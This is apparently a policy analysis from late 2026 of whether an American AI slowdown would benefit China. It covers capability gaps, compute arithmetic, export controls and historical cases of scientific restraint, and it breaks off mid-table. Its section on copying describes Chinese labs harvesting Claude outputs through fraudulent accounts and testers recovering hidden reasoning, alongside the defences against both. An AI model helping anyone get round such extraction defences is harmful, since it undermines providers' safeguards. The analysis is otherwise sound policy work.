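After Dario Amodei called for pacing AI development, American officials repeatedly argued in September 2026 that slowing down would benefit China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the country couldn't have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI companies accountable but also to stay ahead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed slowing down for the same reason. Amodei accepts part of the argument, writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

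Qi quotes JPMorgan's view that two Chinese open-weight models from the summer of 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came close to the best American models and were much cheaper to run. Kumari cites figures from Larridin, a measurement company, which suggest that slightly older Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks at around a fifth of the cost. If Chinese developers reached a dangerous capability during an American pause and released it in an open-weight model, everyone would have it permanently.

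The Chinese government also wants the technology. It has had a national AI plan since 2017, and Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Congress about a newer programme to bring AI into manufacturing, health care and government services. Just Security notes that American intelligence agencies think China wants to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. If all this is right, an American slowdown would give up the country's lead and make AI very little safer.

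But a cheap, popular model isn't necessarily capable enough to lead. By July 2026 seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, which AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* attributes to price rather than capability. Beijing may also be more worried about dangerous models than the argument assumes. Claude Mythos alarmed the White House so much that the administration began, in effect, to require approval for frontier models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether Xi Jinping will do something similar when a Chinese company builds a comparable model, and leaves the question open.

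### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. But Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which Qi cites, puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. Both figures can be right, because Epoch measured time and Stanford measured performance. A small difference in scores can take a long time to close if progress on the test is slow. Two models that get nearly everything right on a test will also score about the same, even if one is much better at harder work.

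The size of the gap also depends heavily on the test. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index of many tests, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, or 28% lower. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its methods and that Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks Chinese companies approach benchmarks in a way that makes their models look a bit closer to the frontier than they are. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* he attributes this to their need for recognition.

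The American lead has also varied widely around the seven-month average. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the Washington think tank SCSP takes approximate values from a chart of Epoch's capability index. The lead was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and 9 points that November. A view based on the January 2025 gap and not updated since would be that China had nearly caught up.

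Epoch dates models by their public release, which probably makes the American lead look too short. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The newsletter ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to Epoch's figure in a December 2026 analysis of how a slowdown would affect Chinese AI. That would make the real lead about nine months, though the two-month adjustment is one writer's personal estimate.

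All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. The forward-looking gap matters more for a slowdown, but it is harder to estimate because it depends on what the follower can still learn from the leader.

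### Following instead of leading

Chinese developers have relied heavily on fast following. ChinaTalk compares this to cycling, where a rider close behind the leader needs much less effort to keep pace because there is less wind resistance. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in the Hindustan Times, compares it to water-skiing, where the skier can sometimes move faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

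The best-known way to follow a leading developer is distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers and tries to collect its reasoning too. American companies at the frontier have no better model to copy, so they rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, which is less efficient. They now use more than half their compute on this and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A Chinese company can avoid some of that computation by distilling. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

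A follower can also save money without copying any answers. It knows which ideas worked, so it runs fewer failed experiments. OpenAI's o1 was the first model trained to reason at length before answering. Within months of its release, several other companies produced reasoning models, some with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Developers also buy specialised data and simulated tasks for training, and ChinaTalk reports that sellers often offer these more widely and at far lower prices a few months after the frontier companies have paid full price. Knowledge also spreads when researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and spies may steal secrets.

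Most of this help depends on someone else going first, and it takes time to use. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the rival would keep making progress during that time.

### What a cut in American compute would cost

ChinaTalk bases its forecast partly on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The leading American developers have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, IFP calculates that this advantage should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. It estimates, partly from experiments with DeepSeek's R1, that distillation lets the Chinese developers make up about 6.5 of those months. That leaves an American lead of about 6.5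 months, close to the gap Epoch measured.

A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. If American companies gave up half their compute, they would lose 3.25 months of their lead. If they gave up three quarters, they would lose all 6.5 months of it. These results are arithmetic on IFP's figures, and neither IFP nor ChinaTalk offers them as a forecast. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* agrees with them. It describes distillation as equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

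The weakest assumption is that distillation would still recover 6.5 months if the lead got smaller. A company can't copy its way past the model it is copying, and the closer it gets, the less there is to copy. IFP's figures fit equally well with the idea that distillation recovers half of whatever lead compute produces. The two assumptions give the same answer today but different answers after a cut:

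| American compute kept | Advantage over China | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation recovers up to 6.5 months | Lead if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | About 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |
| An eighth | 2 times | 3.25 months | None | About 1.6 months |

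Under either assumption, distillation does not put China ahead as long as the Americans have more compute. But the Americans would worry even if China merely drew level, because a company that has caught up needs only one good idea of its own to take the lead.

How much lead each doubling of compute adds is also uncertain. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that a fivefold American advantage will produce a lead of only three to six months, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the lead from a tenfold advantage at one to two years. At 3.25 months per doubling, a tenfold advantage would produce a lead of just under 11 months.

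The arithmetic also treats all compute as equally useful, although a company that had to give up half would presumably drop its least promising experiments first and lose less than 3.25 months. It also assumes a single cut, after which American compute again grows as fast as Chinese compute. A freeze on American compute would shorten the lead much more, because the lead from compute would shrink by another 3.25 months each time China's compute doubled.

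ChinaTalk concludes that if America restricted compute, or the use of AI to automate AI research, it would lose a sizable part of its lead but probably not all of it. That fits the arithmetic for a halving. It is more optimistic than the arithmetic for a cut to a quarter, partly because ChinaTalk starts from a lead of about nine months. Subtracting 6.5 months from nine leaves 2.5, a small margin given that the lead itself is a guess.

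Astral Codex Ten estimated that the ordinary safety laws then under discussion would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training. These laws mainly required companies to test their models, publish safety policies and protect whistleblowers. If a 2% cost works like a 2% loss of compute, it sets a company back by about three days. Competition with China is therefore a poor reason to oppose such a law, though somebody could reasonably oppose it as useless or badly written.

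Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how big a lead would make American officials comfortable with a real slowdown, and got no clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian takes the implicit answer to be that a larger lead is always better. If so, no lead would be large enough to justify slowing down, and having one would not serve the purpose Amodei wants it for.

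### Keeping finished models back instead

American companies could also keep building at full speed but release each model later. ChinaTalk says this would probably preserve the real gap between them and Chinese developers, and might widen it. If fast following saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months, the Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from.

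The delay could look like a failure from outside. People compare the models they can use, and the newest American model on sale would be older during the delay. The gap between public models would therefore shrink, even if the gap between the companies' best models stayed the same. Officials who watched the rankings might conclude that China was catching up and end the delay.

Like the restrictions on Mythos Preview, a release delay gives testers and defenders more time but doesn't address the concern that AI is improving too fast inside the companies. ChinaTalk suggests that release delays could be combined with limits on compute. The delay would then protect part of the lead that would otherwise be lost because of the limits.

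Restricting access to new models would keep Chinese developers from training on the models' answers only if those models were out of reach. A company that sells its new model to a few hundred approved customers has to trust them not to pass on the answers, and a thief who stole the parameters could run the model directly.

### How much copying goes on

If distillation is worth anywhere near half the gap, Chinese companies should be doing a lot of it, and American companies say they are. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of exchanging more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of these, mostly about coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day. By September Anthropic was reporting more than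 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months, 151 million of them from Alibaba.

SCSP warns that counts like these are allegations by the model's provider that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also wants tighter controls on its Chinese competitors, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture. The White House says Moonshot used both illicit American data and banned American chips in Thailand.

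Message counts don't measure how much the messages helped. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (short pieces of text), enough to improve a model meaningfully. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. He also thinks that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and that another model's answers can't replace those attempts. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that distillation gives a model an excellent start but doubts that Chinese companies would suffer greatly without it. But Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double, which is close to IFP's view.

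Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, because a company that relied on it could keep closing the gap with the leader but would struggle to overtake it. He admitted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. This may be the most useful test of how much distillation matters, though it covers only one company and his remarks come from a Chinese blog's paraphrase. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the damage. If he is right, distillation helps developers a good deal, yet at least one large Chinese developer has decided to do without it.

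American companies are now trying to impose the same test on everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect people who are collecting answers in bulk. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses. It says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%, and that they might cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%.

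If messages fell in proportion to these reductions, a 90% cut would still leave about 18 million over five months, more than Anthropic reported in February. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round its defences, and grey-market resellers in China already sell access to Claude and sometimes sell customers' conversations as training data. Martindale considers these third-party conversations much harder to stop than direct attacks (*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

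Coding may be the easiest skill for Chinese developers to copy. When Claude edits a file or runs a test on a customer's computer, the customer has to be able to see what it did. A Chinese developer can train a model on those actions without seeing Claude's hidden reasoning, then check the resulting code by running it. Coding is also among the skills that most worry advocates of a slowdown, because it would help an AI system build its successor or break into somebody's network.

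### What Chinese developers could do on their own

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate the abilities that Chinese companies get from the United States from those they would have anyway. The second group sets the speed at which China would continue if America slowed down.

People who think Chinese developers would fill the gap quickly usually cite DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests. Epoch estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much compute to train as o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. DeepSeek had found real improvements, including a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it runs and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. It claimed to have trained a model for $6 million, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a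 day.

Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch's analysis, doubts that ingenuity of this kind can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Researchers need compute to find out whether a new method works on a large model, and AI companies spend most of their compute on such experiments, so a company with more compute can try more ideas. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so American companies can use them too. An improvement that makes everyone twice as efficient leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged. Ho acknowledges that a big breakthrough could change this and that his evidence is limited.

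DeepSeek's record does support the counter-view in another way. If American companies stopped improving their methods during a slowdown and Chinese companies didn't, American improvements would no longer offset Chinese ones. Whether American companies stopped would depend on the rules of the slowdown. A limit on the size of training runs would leave their researchers free to look for better methods, but a ban on using AI to do AI research might not.

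People who expect China to overtake America also point to its engineers, electricity and data. More than half the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, but many of them work in America. Qian cites research which found that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* warns that America could still drive them away. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that is of little use for AI without chips. As for data, companies in both countries pretrain on much the same internet, and only about 1.1% of it is in Chinese.

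Chinese developers could still make progress on their own. They have good researchers and extensive experience with reinforcement learning, and they could train on what they have already copied. ChinaTalk estimates that even without any fast following, they would be 13 to 14 months behind. In a slowdown lasting several years, which Eli Lifland wants, their own progress would matter far more than how quickly they can copy.

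### Where the customers would go

A slowdown might also help Chinese developers by sending them some of American companies' customers, and they could use the revenue to pay for better models. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue but doubts that all of it would go to China.

According to 80,000 Hours, the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10% as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If customers moved a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business to Chinese models and paid a fifth of the price, Chinese developers would gain revenue equal to 2% of the American companies' total. This would increase their own revenue by about a fifth, which would help them but hardly transform them. They might not get all of it, because anyone can run an open-weight model, so much of the money may go to whoever hosts it.

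Many customers would be satisfied with their current models and keep using them, since a slowdown in training wouldn't take those models off the market. Customers who need the newest abilities would be the most likely to leave, but a Chinese model that was still months behind wouldn't have those abilities.

Extra revenue also buys less in China than elsewhere. Lambert describes developers there with more money than they can spend on compute, because they can't get the chips. But smaller companies like Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and have to keep releasing new models to raise funds, so a few more customers might decide whether they survive.

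### Chips and the governments that control them

All these estimates depend on how much compute Chinese companies can get, and governments have more say over that than any AI developer does. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML can build. American rules also bar Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, and since December 2024 the rules have covered the fast memory that AI chips need.

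Export controls have had an obvious effect on Chinese chip manufacturing. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an IFP estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The effect on models is less obvious, since Chinese companies have kept releasing good ones. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that controls raise costs but do not create an absolute barrier, and that it is harder to stop one training run than to hold back a whole industry. Controls that fail to stop DeepSeek from gathering enough chips for one impressive model may still have prevented ten other companies from doing the same.

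Chinese companies have also got around the rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. IFP's more recent estimate is a fifth. In one case, smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with labels for a made-up brand.

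Chinese developers have found it easier to rent chips than to buy them, because US export rules long restricted where a chip could go but not who could use it over the internet. IFP estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's compute. In 2025, four engineers carried hard drives of training data in their suitcases on a flight from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers.

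An American Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts certain overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Guidance issued on 1 December gives some operators until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, has missed its expected November release, and one source thought the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said that if the company lost all its overseas compute, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year.

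The big conglomerates also expect problems. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts the company's model training would slow down. However, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance probably have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and middlemen may find them data centres in other countries.

By the same rough arithmetic, controls that took away a quarter of Chinese developers' compute would put them about another 1.3 months behind. If they lost the smuggled fifth as well, the total would be a little under three months, nearly enough to offset halving American compute. This is an upper limit, because inspectors can't remove chips already running in China, and some operators will get permission to keep renting.

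It is too early to check this against events. Mozilla estimated in September that the gap for open-weight models was three to six months, and Tom's Hardware suggests it could widen to nine. But the new chip rule and the crackdown on distillation arrived within weeks of each other, so a wider gap alone wouldn't show which had caused it. Kyle Chan told VOA that the distillation measures should affect smaller updates first, while the loss of rented compute should mainly hurt the long pretraining runs behind flagship models. If he is right, the timing of any delays may help to show which measure caused them.

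Beijing also controls the supply of chips. In January 2026 the United States approved the sale to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's better chips. To protect its own chip industry, the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off on buying it. Those companies are very short of compute, so the decision suggests that Beijing cares more about independence from American chips than about closing the gap quickly.

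China is still some way from independence in AI hardware. CXMT, a Chinese memory company, has begun to make a type of memory that South Korean firms were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, and Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether they can sustain long training runs. The bank UBS estimates that Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of the AI processors bought in China in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That would make China harder to pressure, but it wouldn't necessarily give it more compute, because the domestic share could rise while the total supply fell.

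The controls therefore allow more time for a slowdown over the next year or two than they are likely to later. Their effect also depends on US policy staying consistent. The government approved H200 exports in January but restricted rented compute in November, and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wants Congress to go further. Its *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* lists bills that would require licences for exports of advanced chips and tie the amount China can import to the amount it can make.

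### How the slowdown looks from China

Chinese commentators have noticed that the Americans who want to slow AI down also tend to want tighter chip controls. Qi's article in the state-run newspaper *Global Times* quotes several who think the call to slow down and the refusal to do so have the same purpose. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, says American companies have watched Chinese models improve and want everyone else to slow down because staying ahead is getting harder. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, calls the talk of AI risk a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments haven't given them an overwhelming lead.

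Ma also predicted that no company would slow down. That was already doubtful when the article came out on 16 September, because OpenAI had paused some of its training in August. OpenAI stopped more training a few days after the article, and Anthropic has since delayed a pretraining run. These were short stops, but both companies gave something up, and neither waited for China to do the same.

The suspicion about motives is harder to dismiss, because Amodei openly says he wants to keep the American lead as large as possible. He thinks the lead makes a slowdown safe, but a Chinese official could just as easily see the slowdown as a way to make the lead respectable. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai similarly describes American policy on distillation as an effort to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, in line with American interests.

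The Chinese government has been more diplomatic about the slowdown. Asked about it, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, criticised fear-mongering and vicious competition and called for open and inclusive development. According to Martindale, Beijing has also warned of countermeasures if America tries to constrain Chinese models.

This reaction makes it harder to hope that American restraint will encourage Chinese restraint. Chip controls and distillation defences give American companies more room to slow down alone, but they also make it easier for Beijing to believe that their purpose is to hold China back. The two governments agreed in September to start a dialogue on AI, and Chinese officials will probably judge American talk of safety there partly by what happens to China's chip supply.

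## Restraint in other sciences: nuclear fission, recombinant DNA, edited embryos and mirror life

Scientists in other fields have also had to decide whether to hold back when foreign rivals might not. Physicists tried to keep work on nuclear fission secret in 1939 and 1940, and biologists suspended some genetic engineering in 1974. More recent campaigns for restraint concern editing human embryos and building bacteria from mirror-image molecules.

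### Fission, 1939–40

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons can split uranium atoms. If each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share their results privately instead of publishing them. When he suggested this to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" According to the historian Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard by assuming it was real.

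On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris group and one at Columbia were the only two doing the crucial experiment. Szilard said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Weeks passed without one, and Fermi didn't mention secrecy in a letter about his own fission work. Joliot's group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March it reported that fission does release neutrons.

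Researchers at Columbia had found the same thing, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay their papers. Szilard and his friends then quickly won support for their plan from leading British physicists. A group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. Under the plan, authors would still send their papers to journals, which would record the date and wait to print them, so nobody would lose credit.

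Joliot refused in early April. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, attributes this to a single letter that an American journal had already published. Weart found that Joliot also refused because he believed in open science, needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power, and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees. A mistaken news report also made it look as though the Americans had already published his main result.

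On 22 April the French group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it is. Physicists in Germany promptly wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and official research began. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences. If Joliot had agreed to wait, German and Soviet physicists would have had to count the neutrons themselves, which few laboratories could do, and this might have delayed them by some months. But the French paper also set off the British research that later helped to convince the Americans, so waiting would have delayed the Allies too.

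After war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States mostly carried on. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors in February 1940. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would produce the element later called plutonium, the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb. Two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the same process in June because they hadn't noticed its connection with fission. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, who was asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without government help. Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original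 dates. The editor of *Physical Review* sent the withheld papers off for publication in March 1946 (APS News, 2024).

The embargo seemed to matter most for the German programme because it hid Fermi's measurement of carbon. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and in spring 1940 Fermi found that carbon was suitable. German physicists measured too much absorption in their graphite, a form of carbon, and turned to heavy water, but never had enough of it. Weart suggested that publishing Fermi's figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

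That now looks unlikely. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reconstruct the German measurements and find that the graphite really was unsuitable. It contained about 7 parts per million of boron, a strong absorber of neutrons, more than any graphite Fermi's team considered. The German army knew about the boron by February 1942 but thought it practically impossible to make purer carbon. The Americans succeeded because they found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and gave its processing the highest wartime priority. Germany was short of coke and needed it for steel. Fermi's figure would have confirmed Werner Heisenberg's prediction that pure carbon absorbs few neutrons, but Germany would still have lacked carbon that was pure enough.

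In the Soviet Union the embargo may have backfired. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on fission, concluded that other countries were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. According to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), Stalin promptly started a Soviet programme. The historian David Holloway describes a slower start in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview*. He says Stalin signed a directive in September 1942 after receiving intelligence about German work, but the project still had roughly a thousand people or fewer in early 1945 and became a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

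Holloway also describes how much the Soviets learned from a paper that did appear. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, published a method for calculating critical mass, the amount of material a bomb needs, after wondering whether he should. Two Soviet physicists used it to calculate a critical mass of 10 kilograms. Later, spies gave the Soviets a British report on the feasibility of a bomb and details of the American plutonium design, which an embargo on journals could not prevent. The embargo also never slowed research in the United States, because the physicists had agreed only to stop publishing.

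### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

Biologists did stop some experiments, but only briefly. Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different sources, often different species. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who was teaching her on a summer course, telephoned Berg to demand that she stop. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz gave up the experiment.

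In the summer of 1973, John Morrow, another student in Mertz's laboratory, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to clone animal DNA in bacteria, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Cohen and Boyer later got the patents. By holding back alone, Mertz delayed cloning of this kind by two years at most, and other people got the credit.

In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking everyone to put off two kinds of experiment until an international conference could assess the risks. According to *Trust in Science* (2017), one kind would put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria, and the other would do the same with DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. Berg later maintained that researchers everywhere had observed the moratorium.

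The conference met at Asilomar, in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* (2020), the participants agreed to build containment into the design of each experiment and match its strictness to the estimated risk. A low-risk experiment might need only good laboratory practice, while a more dangerous one would need a sealed laboratory and bacteria too weak to survive outside. Most of the suspended work could therefore resume under provisional rules, after a pause of about seven months. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

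The recombinant DNA moratorium required relatively little sacrifice, since it covered only a few experiments, was due to end at a conference, and came before anyone had a product to sell. Its proposers were also giving up experiments of their own, so they were hard to dismiss as outsiders or as rivals trying to catch up. Researchers depended on grants and journals, so anyone who ignored the moratorium would have had trouble getting money or credit. Europeans helped write the rules too. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization advised on guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic, which made it harder for a cautious laboratory to complain that foreigners would overtake it.

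Commercial interest soon put more strain on the rules. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Stanford claimed that a patent would help it control the technology safely, but Yi finds little evidence that it did. In the race to clone the gene for insulin, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules by using a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified. Genentech, as a private company without federal grants, wasn't legally bound by the guidelines. In 1978, its scientists and their partners got bacteria to make human insulin using a synthetic gene, which fell under looser rules than one taken from human cells.

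Some historians criticise Asilomar for discussing only laboratory safety and leaving out what companies and governments might do with genetic engineering. The narrow scope probably helped the scientists agree, because three and a half days was enough time to settle how to contain a bacterium but hardly enough to settle the future of human heredity.

### Edited embryos

CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA, forced biologists to return to the question of altering human heredity. An edit made to an embryo can pass to the resulting person's descendants. In 2015 two groups of scientists published appeals for restraint, and an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until safety was established and society broadly agreed. *Trust in Science* notes that this closely followed the pattern of the 1970s: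 private discussions, then a public letter, then a conference.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the CCR5 gene to make them resistant to HIV. Their father carried the virus, but clinics already had safe ways to keep it from infecting a baby, so the girls had little to gain. A third child from an edited embryo was born the following year. Several American scientists had known about the plan, and some had objected privately, but nobody had stopped it.

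In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. China had only guidelines against implanting edited embryos, so it later amended its criminal law to cover the practice. Denis Rebrikov, a biologist in Moscow, said in 2019 that he wanted to try something similar, but the Russian health ministry called it premature.

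The norm failed to prevent the first case but may well have prevented others. He Jiankui's conduct isn't good evidence that such norms are useless. Many laboratories could have done what he did, and he went to prison instead of gaining the fame he had apparently expected.

Companies began to test the norm again in 2025. In November, the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, had raised $30 million to study embryo editing, with backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, had similar aims. Both presented their work as research into preventing inherited disease, and neither had reported a pregnancy by the end of the year. More than 70 countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In the United States, Congress bars the drug regulator from considering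 applications to do so, using a budget clause that it must renew each year. Preventive had reportedly looked at working in the United Arab Emirates.

Earlier in 2025, several scientific and industry bodies for gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on creating edited babies. Their members have a commercial reason to want one, since a scandal could damage the much larger business of treating patients. Companies can therefore have a financial reason to support restraint when one product threatens a more valuable one.

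### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

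Thirty-eight scientists warned in the journal *Science* in December 2024 that nobody should create a whole mirror organism, and they published a supporting technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. If it found enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists thought a mirror organism was at least a decade away, and they asked funders not to pay for attempts to make one. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her own project to build a mirror cell.

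The warning won support. Scientists who met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference issued an appeal against creating mirror life, and researchers continued the discussion at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June. UNESCO's bioethics committee also recommended a precautionary global moratorium that year. Deciding how far a ban should extend is harder. A ban on creating whole organisms would affect almost nobody today, but a ban on making their components, such as a mirror-image version of the machinery that makes proteins, would affect chemists with useful projects under way.

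Of the four attempts at restraint, the one on mirror life came at the earliest stage of the technology. Restraint at this stage requires little sacrifice, because no company depends on selling mirror bacteria and no laboratory is a few weeks from making one. It may also be harder to sustain, because scientists have to maintain the agreement for a decade or more while each step toward making mirror bacteria gets easier.

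### How frontier AI compares

The table compares the four cases with frontier AI on the conditions that seem to have affected whether restraint held.

| Case | Capable groups | Money at stake | Visibility of violations | Professional norms | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers | Two at first, more within a year | Little, beyond hopes of nuclear power | High, since a violation was a published paper | Opposed to secrecy until the war | None behind the American embargo |
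| Recombinant DNA | A small but growing number of laboratories | Little in 1974, much more by 1977 | Fairly high, since researchers wanted to publish | Strong support for a short pause | Conditions on federal grants from 1976 |
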